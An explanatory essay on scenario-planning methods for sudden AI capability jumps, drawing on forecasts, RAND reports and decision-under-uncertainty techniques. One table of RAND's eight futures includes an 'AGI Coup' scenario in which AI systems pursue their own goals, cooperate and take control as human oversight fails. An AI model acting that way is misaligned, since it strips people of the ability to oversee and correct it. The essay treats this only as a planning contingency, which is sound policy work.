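# Scenario planning for AI capability jumps that have no precedent

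## Deep uncertainty, scenarios and capability jumps

In scenario planning, an organisation describes several ways the future might unfold and checks its plans against each. Armies, oil companies, water authorities and transport planners use it when no single forecast is reliable enough to base a large decision on. Governments and AI developers face such a decision because AI capabilities might rise much faster than they have so far, and there is no record of how often such jumps happen or how long they last.

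The word "capability" has two uses in this field. AI capability means what an AI system can do. Response capability means something a government or organisation can do in a crisis, such as detecting an attack, containing a system or compelling a company to act.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk from uncertainty, terms that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the probabilities. Knight's example was a champagne maker who cannot predict which bottles will burst but knows that a steady share will, and so counts the loss as a cost. Under uncertainty, the case is too unusual for the decision-maker to calculate probabilities. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can estimate future demand, perhaps well, but has no record of identical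 factories to calculate from.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the American policy research organisation RAND, gave "deep uncertainty" its usual meaning, which is a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the outcomes are. Water planning on the Colorado River is an example. Climate models differ on how much water the river will carry in fifty years, and the states that share it have different but defensible forecasts of demand. Unlike Knight's manufacturer, who only has to make up his own mind, the river's managers need a plan that people with conflicting models can all accept.

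Warren Walker and co-authors turned the distinction into a scale. The examples here are illustrations.

| Level | What planners can say about the future | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One future, clear enough to plan on | Next year's school intake in a town |
| 2 | Several futures, each with a probability | Claims on a large book of fire insurance |
| 3 | Several futures, in order of likelihood | An election with few polls |
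| 4 | Many plausible futures, with no agreed order | The Colorado River in fifty years |
| 5 | Futures that nobody can list | The uses of a technology not yet invented |

Levels 4 and 5 count as deep uncertainty.

An old objection to the concept of deep uncertainty comes from the theory of subjective probability that Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage developed. On this theory, a person can attach a probability to anything, because one can always ask at what odds they would bet, so Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty disappears. The objection has force for a lone decision-maker, but it is much weaker against the part of the definition that concerns disagreement. If five agencies hold different odds, and no evidence will bring them together before the deadline, the group has no probability to act on, however precise each agency's own may be. AI fits this description, because many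 people publish precise probabilities about it and those probabilities are far apart.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast gives the probability or timing of an outcome, and people can eventually check it against what happened. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future that planners use to test plans rather than to predict what will happen. Its author has to explain how each event leads to the next, and a plan can fail at those steps.

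Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed story of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, accepted this trade-off in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out the details produces specific hypotheses, which are valuable even if any particular one is unlikely.

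In practice, scenarios and forecasts get mixed. The timeline of *AI 2027* was close to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the writing began. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since graded it against events as if it were a forecast, and in August 2026 judged that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Anyone who borrows such a scenario needs to know whether its authors meant it as a forecast.

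Herman Kahn started scenario planning at RAND in the 1950s, when he wrote what he called scenarios for the US military, accounts of the future written as if by people living in it. Gaston Berger developed something similar in France at about the same time. Pierre Wack took the method into business at Royal Dutch Shell from 1971. Many companies then planned on an "official future", usually extrapolated from current trends. The 1973 oil shock upset those forecasts and made scenario planning famous, though how much the scenarios helped Shell is still disputed.

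Planners who work this way need a few terms. The right-hand column uses one invented case throughout, an electricity regulator worried about AI-assisted attacks on the grid.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy data | Measurements of something related to the event of interest, for use when nobody has observed the event itself | AI scores in hacking contests |
| Reference class | A set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate, meaning how often the thing happens in such cases | Earlier releases of new attack tools |
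| Robust strategy | One that does acceptably well across many scenarios, though it may be the best in none | A budget split between software repair and backup power |
| Regret | The difference between a strategy's result in a scenario and the best result any available strategy would have had there | Extra days of blackout that a better plan would have avoided |
| No-regret action | One that helps, without serious side effects, whichever scenario arrives | A current list of emergency contacts |
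| Signpost | An observable indicator that shows which scenario is becoming more likely | The longest hacking task an AI system finishes unaided |
| Trigger | The value of a signpost at which a prepared action is meant to start | A task that takes a skilled person one week |
| Lead time | The time between the decision to act and the moment the action takes effect | Eight months to deliver the generators |
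| Tabletop exercise | A rehearsal in which participants play decision-makers who face an invented crisis | Officials spend a day handling a fictional blackout |

### What counts as a capability jump

A capability jump is a rise in AI performance on a stated measure that is much larger or faster than the earlier trend. Without a measure and a trend, the claim that a jump has happened has no definite meaning.

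The choice of measure can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as done only if every step is right. A system that gets each step right 60% of the time finishes the task 0.6% of the time, since 0.6^10 is about 0.006. At 70% per step it finishes 2.8% of the time, at 80% about 11%, and at 90% about 35%. A plot of accuracy per step shows a straight line, while a plot of finished tasks stays near zero and then rises steeply.

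*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the field, cites work by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) on abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. Improvement looked smooth when the researchers scored the probability a model gave to the right answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong. Such jumps can still be dangerous. A power station's defenders care whether an attack succeeds from start to finish, and the success rate can rise suddenly even when the underlying improvement is smooth. A smoother measure may give them warning of that rise.

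Whether a rise in capability counts as a jump depends just as much on which trend it is compared with. The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long those tasks take skilled humans. From 2019 to 2025 that length doubled about every seven months, a 3.3-fold increase each year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at four months, an eightfold increase each year. An eightfold rise in a year would therefore be a jump relative to the older trend but normal for the newer one.

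Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used in products, and when it measurably affects the economy or national security. A capability jump can happen inside a developer well before customers or economists see any sign of it.

### Three senses of "without precedent"

People who call advanced AI unprecedented can mean three different things, and each leaves planners with different evidence.

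People who call an event unprecedented may mean only that this particular event has never occurred. COVID-19 was new in 2019, but health planners had records of earlier pandemics. Others may mean that nothing similar has happened. The first nuclear explosion, in 1945, had no similar earlier cases from which to estimate a base rate, but physicists had run a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in 1942 and could calculate from it. Still others may mean that nobody has observed the mechanism that would produce the event. Someone thinking about atomic bombs in 1930 was in that position, because fission was not discovered until 1938.

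The most important mechanism for AI is a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Hardly anyone disputes that this would be new. In late 2026, forecasters were still estimating when an AI system would first be able to do all of AI research alone.

Researchers disagree about whether a similar class exists. Sarma and colleagues call artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level) unprecedented, and conclude that historical analogies have limited value. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), place AI among general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which took decades to change the economy. Sarma and colleagues also make this comparison, noting that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four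 decades after factories began to adopt electric power. But they consider it limited because software can spread almost at once and very capable AI might speed its own adoption.

Experts are split on the same point. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a question on how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of other technologies. On average, experts gave 35% to a "technology of the century", such as electricity, 24% to a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and 11% to the top level, where the only example is the rise of humans. Most of that probability is on kinds of change that have happened before. These answers support a precedent for the size of the change but don't address its speed, since a technology can match electricity in importance and arrive much faster.

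The claim that nobody has observed the mechanism was stronger a few years ago. Sarma and colleagues note reports that AI tools substantially boost programming and machine-learning research, and that OpenAI called a February 2026 model its first that was "instrumental in creating itself". They add that humans still direct research strategy. A personal blog, therandomarchivist's *2027*, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI rated a later model, Astra 6.2, "High" for AI self-improvement. The blog is a weak source, and most of the underlying claims come from companies with an interest in making them. Still, some of the self-improvement loop is now visible. Nobody has observed it running without human researchers, which is the stage that would produce the largest jump.

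### Why forecasts do not settle the matter

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AGI would arrive. Its median expert gave 2050, and its median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting contests) gave 2047. The experts' date carries a condition that is easy to lose. They put an 80% chance on AGI arriving before 2100 at all, and 2050 is the median only if it does. Given arrival, they put 25% on 2039 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. Multiplying through gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date at which AGI becomes more likely than not lies somewhere after 2050. (This treats the median answers as if one person had given them all, which is only an approximation.)

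Kokotajlo's median in April 2026, for what the AI Futures Project calls an automated coder, was mid-2028.

Much of the 22-year gap arises because the two dates are for different milestones, and a person could believe both without contradiction. The Institute's AGI must be on sale, cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour, and outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. More than half the panel must also agree that it exists. An automated coder concerns one occupation in one company. It arrives when a leading AI developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

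Wording alone can shift a forecast by more than that. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the AGI definition on the forecasting site Metaculus as too strict because it includes robotics and too lax because it leaves out long projects and new scientific insight.

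Differences in definition do not explain all of the disagreement between forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo work in the same group and used the same model to forecast the same milestone, the automated coder, but Lifland's median was mid-2030, two years later than Kokotajlo's.

These dates also change. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029 and Lifland's early 2032. The shift came partly from new data and partly from judgement. Kokotajlo was impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and cut the length of task he thought an automated coder must handle from three years of human work to one. The AI Futures Project's update of August 2026 brought the dates slightly closer again. Before that update, some of the forecasters had been estimating when milestones would actually appear, and others when they would appear if nobody slowed AI down. All of them now assume progress as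 fast as is technically feasible. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, after lowering the forecasting model's figures because he thought they were too confident. A government has to use such numbers with care, because they assume no slowdown and it might itself slow AI down.

By mid-November 2026 the group had updated once more. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of its shift towards earlier dates, but openly disagreed with the group by putting the chance of an AI system that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Forecasts have also reversed over a longer period. Among the forecasters in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026), only one moved his date closer during 2025, while everyone who updated between January and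 April 2026 did so. An organisation that tied its plans to the latest consensus would have revised them in opposite directions within about a year.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that more discussion does not close the gaps. Experts still disagree substantially when they share definitions and information, and people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. This judgement rests on a broad reading of the literature that the RAND team says was not a systematic review, and language models drafted most of the review's text under human checking. But other evidence supports the conclusion. In one tournament the review cites, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured deliberation. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found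 that disagreement between experts made up about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

### Forecasts as inputs to scenarios

Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners use forecasts to structure scenarios and stop treating them as dates to optimise around. They take defence planning as their model, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. These officials pick contingencies that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially those for which preparation is lacking, and develop responses to them.

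An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening knows little about whether any available action would change that chance. The RAND team therefore wants forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how timelines would shift under a different investment or diplomatic policy. Even a perfect forecast would be only one input to a decision, because two officials who accept it may have different aims, options, constraints and tolerance for risk. Forecasts can also change what they describe. Moore's Law, for example, began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry worked to meet.

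Forecasts are still useful. Sarma and colleagues rate as robust the trends in computing power and investment and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates over the past five years, but they give specific predicted years a low rating. A planner can take the range of dates from the forecasts and build different scenarios around the questions that divide forecasters, such as whether present methods will be enough and how fast the economy will absorb the results.

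The weak point is the word "plausible", because calling one future plausible and another implausible already involves a rough judgement of probability. Without such a judgement, planners could justify spending on any sufficiently frightening scenario. The RAND team warns that appeals to catastrophic risk can justify almost any level of precautionary spending, while the losses from excess caution, such as research that nobody pursues, are hard to count. It also concedes that on the shortest timelines many preparations would not be ready in time.

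Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it counts on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later. On the figures above, a plan must cover outcomes ranging from the full automation of AI research in 2027 to a world still without AGI in 2065, which the Institute's median expert gives a chance of about 40%.

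## Choosing a planning method

Planners can choose from many methods for deep uncertainty. Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues, in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, list 28 resources and 16 tools, and note that practical use remains limited and that the material leans towards water management. A method that works for a river may need things that nobody has for AI, such as a long record of flows. Four questions help a planner check this before committing to one:

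1. Is there a usable model linking actions to outcomes?
2. Can the main uncertainties be listed?
3. Will there be warning before the harm?
4. Can the action be reversed or staged?

Methods that rank plans by calculation need a model of how each plan would change the outcome. A water authority can add a new dam to a model of the river and calculate reservoir levels in thousands of simulated futures, but no government has a model that calculates how a licensing rule for AI would affect the damage from a capability jump. The AI Futures Project has a model, but it estimates when milestones arrive rather than what a ministry's actions would change, so a ministry cannot use it to rank its plans.

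Planners can list the uncertainties at level 4 of Walker's scale but not at level 5. Planners for AI are somewhere between the two. They can list unknowns such as how much the best systems will cost to train and whether rivals will be able to copy them, but they can't be sure the list includes whatever turns out to matter most. The less they trust the list, the more they should spend on abilities that are useful in many kinds of crisis.

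*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a RAND report for the US Army, gives a short procedure for deciding whether to act now or wait. Planners estimate how soon the trouble could come, how well they could foresee it and how long their response would take. They can wait if they expect a warning early enough for the response to take effect, or if a response begun after the event would work quickly enough to be useful. Otherwise they should consider acting now. The electricity regulator in the earlier example needs eight months to get its generators, so it cannot wait for a signpost that gives one month's notice.

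A planner needs more confidence before taking an action that is hard to reverse. If the jump never comes, a ministry that hired twenty engineers can move them to other work, but one that closed the country's data centres may have lost the companies for good. Some large actions can be split into stages, for instance by paying a supplier now for the right to order generators later. Methods that adjust a plan as evidence arrives depend on such stages.

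### Intuitive logics

Intuitive logics is the academic name for the workshop method that most people mean by scenario planning. Wack developed it at Shell. Peter Schwartz, who later led Shell's scenario team, and Paul Schoemaker, a business scholar who had also worked at Shell, set it out in steps that other organisations could follow.

The group starts with a decision and a date, such as which AI laws to pass for the next five years. It lists the forces that could affect the decision and separates those already settled from those still open. Wack's example of a settled force was heavy rain in the upper Ganges, which is followed within days by a flood downstream. The group then ranks the open forces by how much they matter and how uncertain they are, and picks two that score high on both and do not depend closely on each other. Each becomes an axis with two ends, and crossing the axes gives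 four scenarios. For each scenario, participants write an account of how the present could lead there and check that its parts fit together. One of Schoemaker's checks is whether the powerful people in the story would accept their position in it. Finally, the group tests the decision in all four scenarios and looks for early signs that would show which one is unfolding.

Suppose the axes are the speed of AI progress (slow or fast) and the number of developers at the frontier (few or many), and the decision is whether to pass a law requiring government tests before a model's release. The law works reasonably well with slow progress and few developers. With fast progress and few developers, a company may have a dangerous system for months before it seeks to release it and has to submit it for testing. With many developers, some will be abroad or will ignore the law, and fast progress leaves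 little time to find them.

Dewar and colleagues retell a case from Schwartz's book in which Shell used the method and acted on the results. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field, an investment that depended on high gas prices. European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet share of their gas market to 35%. Shell's planners wrote a scenario, "The Greening of Russia", in which Soviet reform ended that limit and prices fell. They identified people who might lead such a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Because the scenario was plausible, Shell worked harder to cut the platform's cost and avoided paying high prices for other oil companies. Schwartz was describing his own team's success, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence.

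The two-axis method needs no model, and a group can finish in weeks. Its results depend heavily on who is in the room and which axes they choose. Adding axes soon produces too many scenarios to write. Kritik Bakis' online essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* derives eight worlds from three two-way questions: whether progress accelerates towards superintelligence, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is truly racing. Ten such questions would give 1,024 worlds. Morphological analysis, which is part of building scenario sets, handles longer lists by removing contradictory combinations.

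### Backcasting

In backcasting, planners start from a future they want and work backwards to the present. The Canadian energy researcher John Robinson gave the method its name in 1982. He thought energy forecasts mostly extended existing trends and so made them look inevitable. He wanted to know whether a different energy system was feasible and what it would take.

Planners describe the end state in terms that someone could check, and set a date for it. They list the limits they must respect, such as a budget, and the conditions they cannot control. They then work backward from the end state to today, asking at each step what would have to be in place just before. Last, they examine the cost and side effects of the whole path, and change the goal or the path if these are unacceptable.

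A government might want to be able, 18 months from now, to order a dangerous AI system offline within a day and confirm that the developer has obeyed. Working backwards, it needs trained inspectors by month 16. Their training takes six months and requires legal access to developers' sites, so the law granting that access must be in force by month 10. If parliament takes eight months to pass the bill, ministers must introduce it by month 2. A plan written forwards from today could easily schedule the bill for the second half of the year.

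Backcasting suits response capability, which a government largely controls, much better than AI capability, which it mostly does not. It also needs a goal that the parties accept. Because planners trace a path to success, they can finish a backcast without asking what happens if the jump comes in month 5.

### Assumption-Based Planning

An organisation that already has a plan can start by looking for the plan's weak points rather than by imagining the future. RAND developed this method, called Assumption-Based Planning, for the US Army. The Army had planned for one most likely future, extrapolated from trends, but could no longer do so when the Soviet bloc collapsed. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* also recommends the method to non-military agencies.

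To find a plan's important assumptions, planners write down what it takes for granted about the future. An assumption is important only if the plan would have to change significantly without it. The Army's future doctrine assumed that American troops would fight alongside other nations, but it would still work if they fought alone. It also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective, and it would be in serious trouble if they were not. Dewar calls such assumptions "load-bearing" in his later book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning*. The RAND team found 23 assumptions in the doctrine, 15 stated and eight unstated. Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find and often the most valuable. The team advises looking at a plan's choices, such as a preference for attack over defence, and asking what the planners must have believed about the world to make them.

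To find which assumptions could fail, planners set a time horizon and look for plausible events within it, including ones they don't expect, that would break each assumption. For the Army, RAND used a Delphi exercise, in which experts answer separately, see each other's answers and then revise their own. To stop them from extrapolating from the news, the team asked them to imagine that they had slept for 30 years. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army now did. Sixteen people began and 14 finished all three rounds. Their questions revealed the changes they thought possible, such as a United Nations with enough troops to enforce its own sanctions. RAND matched these changes with the list of assumptions and picked four vulnerable assumptions to study in detail.

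A **signpost** shows that an assumption is becoming more or less likely to fail. It should be unambiguous and hard to fake. Weapons gave the Army fairly good signposts, because a public demonstration usually comes some years before an army has the weapon in use. But for a scenario in which the United Nations replaced the United States as the main peacekeeper, a workshop could find no single event that would clearly mark the change.

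Planners define **shaping actions**, which are attempts to control whether the assumption fails. One example is research that keeps long-range weapons ahead of countermeasures. If planners decide they would welcome the failure, they can try to cause it.

**Hedging actions** prepare the organisation for the failure of an assumption when it could not prevent that failure. In the RAND team's example of a picnic on a day when it might rain, clearing a space indoors beforehand is a hedge, while carrying the table inside can wait until it rains. To find hedges for a serious plan, the planners imagine in detail a world in which the assumption has failed, and plan again for that world. This step takes more work than any other.

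The method also shows which hedges are urgent. If an assumption is expected to hold for at least 25 years and its hedge takes eight years to complete, the organisation can wait 17 years before starting the hedge. If the assumption is expected to hold for 20 years and the hedge takes 20, work has to begin now.

Assumption-Based Planning improves existing plans but does not produce new ones. It failed when RAND tried it on an Army list of desirable equipment. The list ignored cost, so it involved no hard choices from which RAND could infer the planners' beliefs. A national AI strategy that promises both rapid growth and strict safety, with no budget for either, would be just as hard to analyse.

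Planners examine failures one at a time, which is a more serious limit for AI. Ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 1,023 combinations (2^10 − 1), and Dewar and colleagues recommend testing the ten individually except where a combination clearly matters. A capability jump is likely to need such an exception because it could make several assumptions fail at once, such as that attackers need skilled staff, that companies can repair software as fast as others find its flaws, and that officials will have weeks to decide.

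### RAND's eight futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, drew on this method to describe the world after AGI. They had no existing plan to analyze, so they worked in a different order. They read the literature, drafted scenarios and tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and writers on geopolitics, some of them former policymakers. The early scenarios shown to interviewees included a scientific renaissance under strict controls, a halt to AGI and three kinds of failed governance. The team then revised these into eight scenarios and wrote out the assumptions behind each.

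The eight scenarios combine two variables. The first is whether several actors develop AGI or a single one leads. The second is the outcome: the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose, or development stops.

| Scenario | What happens | An assumption it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| *Several actors* | | |
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The United States and its allies adopt AGI fastest and restrict rivals' access to chips | A technical lead brings lasting power |
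| Cold War 2 | The United States and China reach rough parity and compete for influence | AGI stays so expensive that only large firms and states can build it |
| The Wild Frontier | AGI spreads to states, companies and criminals | AGI is cheap and easy to build |
| The Corked Bottle | An accident leads to a treaty, which both powers quietly evade | The accident comes early enough to act on |
| *One actor leads* | | |
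| The New '90s | The US government takes direct control of development and rivals fall behind | The United States needs little from other countries |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China uses AGI for surveillance and administration, and gains influence abroad | AGI cures old weaknesses of authoritarian rule |
| The AGI Coup | AI systems pursue their own goals and take control | Human oversight fails and the systems cooperate |
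| Mushroom Cloud Computing | China, afraid of falling behind for good, turns to military threats or force | Control of key supplies, such as chips, can stop a rival |

The assumptions are the most useful part for a planner because some of them are opposites. Cold War 2 and The Wild Frontier differ mainly in how much AGI costs to build, so the cost of training a leading system is an obvious signpost. But Pavel and colleagues do not list signposts, hedging actions or policy recommendations for each scenario, so a government that adopted the eight futures would still have to do the second half of Assumption-Based Planning itself.

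The team chose these futures for the size of their effects, not their likelihood. It admits that the two axes influence each other and that interviewing mainly AI experts may have tilted the scenarios towards technical matters. The second axis sorts the scenarios by what happens to American power, which is of limited use to a government in, say, Brazil. It is also an outcome, whereas both axes in an intuitive-logics workshop would normally be causes. Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and transformative. In their scenarios AGI can be stopped, but it never proves too difficult to build, so a government would need to add at least one scenario in which AI progress is slow.

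### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for people who have a model and a best estimate but don't trust them much. It grew out of work on mechanical reliability, where an engineer may know that a beam is cracked but not where or how badly. Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* explains that the user wants to know how wrong the data and models can be while the design still gives an adequate result.

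An invented case shows the calculation. A ministry's best estimate is that it will face 10 serious AI-assisted attacks a month, and it can accept losses of up to £20m a month. Write u for the true number of attacks and h for the size of the error as a share of the estimate. For any h, the possible values of u run from 10(1 − h) to 10(1 + h). The robustness of a plan is the largest h for which its losses stay acceptable over that whole range:

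robustness(plan) = max { h : loss(plan, u) ≤ 20 for every u with |u − 10| ≤ 10h }

| Plan | Monthly loss, £m | Loss at the estimate, £m | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 2 + u | 12 | 80% |
| Backup systems | 10 + 0.5u | 15 | 100% |
| Emergency powers, which the law allows only above 25 attacks | 2 + 1.5u up to 25 attacks, then 18 | 17 | 20% |

Software repair is the best plan if the estimate is right. But if the ministry can accept losses of up to £20m, backup systems allow for a larger error, because their losses pass that limit at 20 attacks and those of software repair at 18. The ranking reverses if the limit is £16m. Software repair then stays within it for errors of up to 40%, and backup systems only up to 20%. Ben-Haim's theory also covers good luck, which he calls opportuneness. If there are only six attacks, software repair brings losses down to £8m, while losses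 with backup systems never fall below £10m.

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician, has criticised the theory for years as "voodoo decision making", and returned to it in *Review 2-2022* (2022), his review of a chapter by Ben-Haim. His main objection is that the search begins at the best estimate and stops as soon as a plan fails. Under severe uncertainty the estimate may be badly wrong, in which case the calculation has examined the wrong range of values. For example, the third plan in the table has the lowest robustness because it fails between 12 and 25 attacks. But if AI makes attacks so easy that there are 300 a month, a level the info-gap calculation never reaches, this plan costs £18m, while backup systems cost £160m and software repair £302m.

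Sniedovich also argues that info-gap robustness is a version of an old rule, Abraham Wald's maximin, which is to choose the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. Ben-Haim rejects the comparison. He argues that when a worst-case analysis covers everything possible, there may be no limit to how bad the worst case is, while his method requires only an adequate result and doesn't need such a limit.

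Defenders of the theory accept that the search is local, but reply that it starts from the best estimate available. It is useful to know whether a plan fails when that estimate is off by 5% or survives an error of 200%. The ecologist Mark Burgman, who used the theory to plan protection for the endangered orange-bellied parrot, valued it as a formal way to explore speculations that people make intuitively anyway.

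The reply is convincing when there is some reason to think the estimate is close, as with the delivery time of a generator, but much less so for an unprecedented capability jump. Planners who start from different forecasters' dates will search different regions and may well rank the same plans differently. Using the recent trend as the estimate does not help much, since a jump is by definition a large departure from the trend.

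### Comparing the methods

The table adds five methods that suit later stages. Morphological analysis builds sets of scenarios from many uncertainties. In Robust Decision Making, analysts use a model to test each strategy in many possible futures and see where it fails. Capability-based planning develops general abilities rather than a response to one threat. Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways are sequences of actions with triggers for moving from one to the next. Tabletop exercises let participants rehearse decisions.

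| Method | Usable model? | List of uncertainties? | Warning? | Reversible or staged action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive logics | Not needed | Needed, with two that matter most | Not needed | Not needed |
| Backcasting | A rough causal path is enough | Not needed, but the goal must be clear | Not needed | Needs actions that form stages |
| Assumption-Based Planning | Not needed, but there must be a plan | The plan's own assumptions are enough | Useful; without it, slow hedges start now | Useful, since some hedges can then wait |
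| Info-gap theory | Needed, with a best estimate | Needed, as quantities | Not needed | Not needed |
| Morphological analysis | Not needed | Needed, with possible values for each | Not needed | Not needed |
| Robust Decision Making | Needed, and fast enough to run many times | Needed, usually as ranges | Not needed | Not needed |
| Capability-based planning | Not needed, though it helps | A range of tasks is enough | Not needed if the abilities already exist | Useful for spreading the cost |
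| Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways | Usually needed, to find when an action stops working | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Tabletop exercises | Not needed | One crisis is enough | Not needed | Not needed |

"Not needed" means only that the method can run without the item. An intuitive-logics workshop can produce four scenarios even if a capability jump will come without warning, but the participants still have to decide how to deal with the lack of warning.

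### A government with 18 months

Suppose a national government wants to be ready for a capability jump in 18 months. Its advisers have no agreed model, their list of uncertainties is incomplete, and they doubt that a developer would notice a jump and report it in time. Some possible actions, such as hiring, are easy to reverse, but others, such as closing data centres, are not.

Robust Decision Making is unsuitable as the main method. It can use rival models, but each must estimate a policy's results, and 18 months is a short time to build one that ministers would trust. Info-gap theory has the same problem and also needs a defensible best estimate, which isn't available. Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways are unsuitable because they rely on triggers, and a jump might happen inside a company before any trigger is visible. The government can still use all three for narrower questions where it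 has data, such as how much backup power hospitals need.

None of the remaining methods is enough by itself. An intuitive-logics workshop describes possible futures but doesn't produce a schedule. Backcasting does, but the schedule assumes success. Officials can use Assumption-Based Planning to find the weak points in their present plan, though they may miss failures that happen together. Capability-based planning helps them decide which abilities to build, but only if someone has first described the situations in which those abilities would be used. Exercises test whether people can carry out a plan, so officials need to have a plan first.

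The government could begin with its existing plan. If that plan relies on testing models before release, one load-bearing assumption is that a system cannot do serious harm before testers see it. A shaping action would be an agreement that gives testers access to models that companies are still using only internally. A hedge would be a team with the legal power to contain an unforeseen incident. The government could then hold a short scenario workshop to look for futures in which this assumption fails together with others. Canada's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a similar workshop at national level in spring 2025. The main finding, reported in *AI National Security Scenarios*, was that governments must prepare for the full range of AI futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

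Once planners have chosen the abilities, they can use a backcast to set the dates. If the deadline is month 18, a law that takes 12 months must begin by month 6. A secure computing centre that takes 24 months cannot be ready in time, so the government must start with a smaller part of it or rent an existing one.

The 18 months is also an assumption, and the jump could come in month 3. The government should therefore begin with measures that take effect within days, such as naming the minister who decides, agreeing how to reach the developers at night and finding out what existing law allows.

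## Using proxy data to judge how large and sudden a jump could be

A government that has 18 months to prepare will ask how likely a capability jump is in that time and how large it could be. No record of such jumps exists, so any answer has to come from proxy data. Planners can look at how often other technologies have jumped, split the event into parts that have records, or extend the trends in AI test results. Each approach produces a number that depends on the planners' choices, and those choices are easy to forget once the number is in a briefing.

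### How often other technologies have jumped

AI Impacts published its *Discontinuous progress investigation* in 2015 and substantially updated it in 2020. The investigation covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to the power of explosives. Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, was one of its four main authors.

The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the machine is 95 years early. The researchers counted every jump of more than ten years and classed those of 100 years or more as large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation.

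| | All jumps over 10 years | Large | Robust | Robust and large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 16 (42%) | 12 (32%) |

AI Impacts began with inventions that looked like jumps, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and then searched for measures with enough data. The 32% is therefore not the chance that a technology picked at random will make a large jump, and AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. It also followed some trends for only short periods, so it may have missed jumps, and it expects that many minor errors remain.

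A planner with a five-year horizon also needs a rate per year, because some of these trends run for centuries. The average was 0.001 robust, large jumps per trend per year, or about a 0.5% chance per trend over five years. For a planner who watches 20 unrelated measures, the chance of such a jump in at least one of them is about 10% over the same period.

The choice of curve to fit to past growth can matter more than the data. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the size of British warships, a stand-in for all large ships, had been growing faster and faster. If large ships as a whole followed that accelerating trend, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

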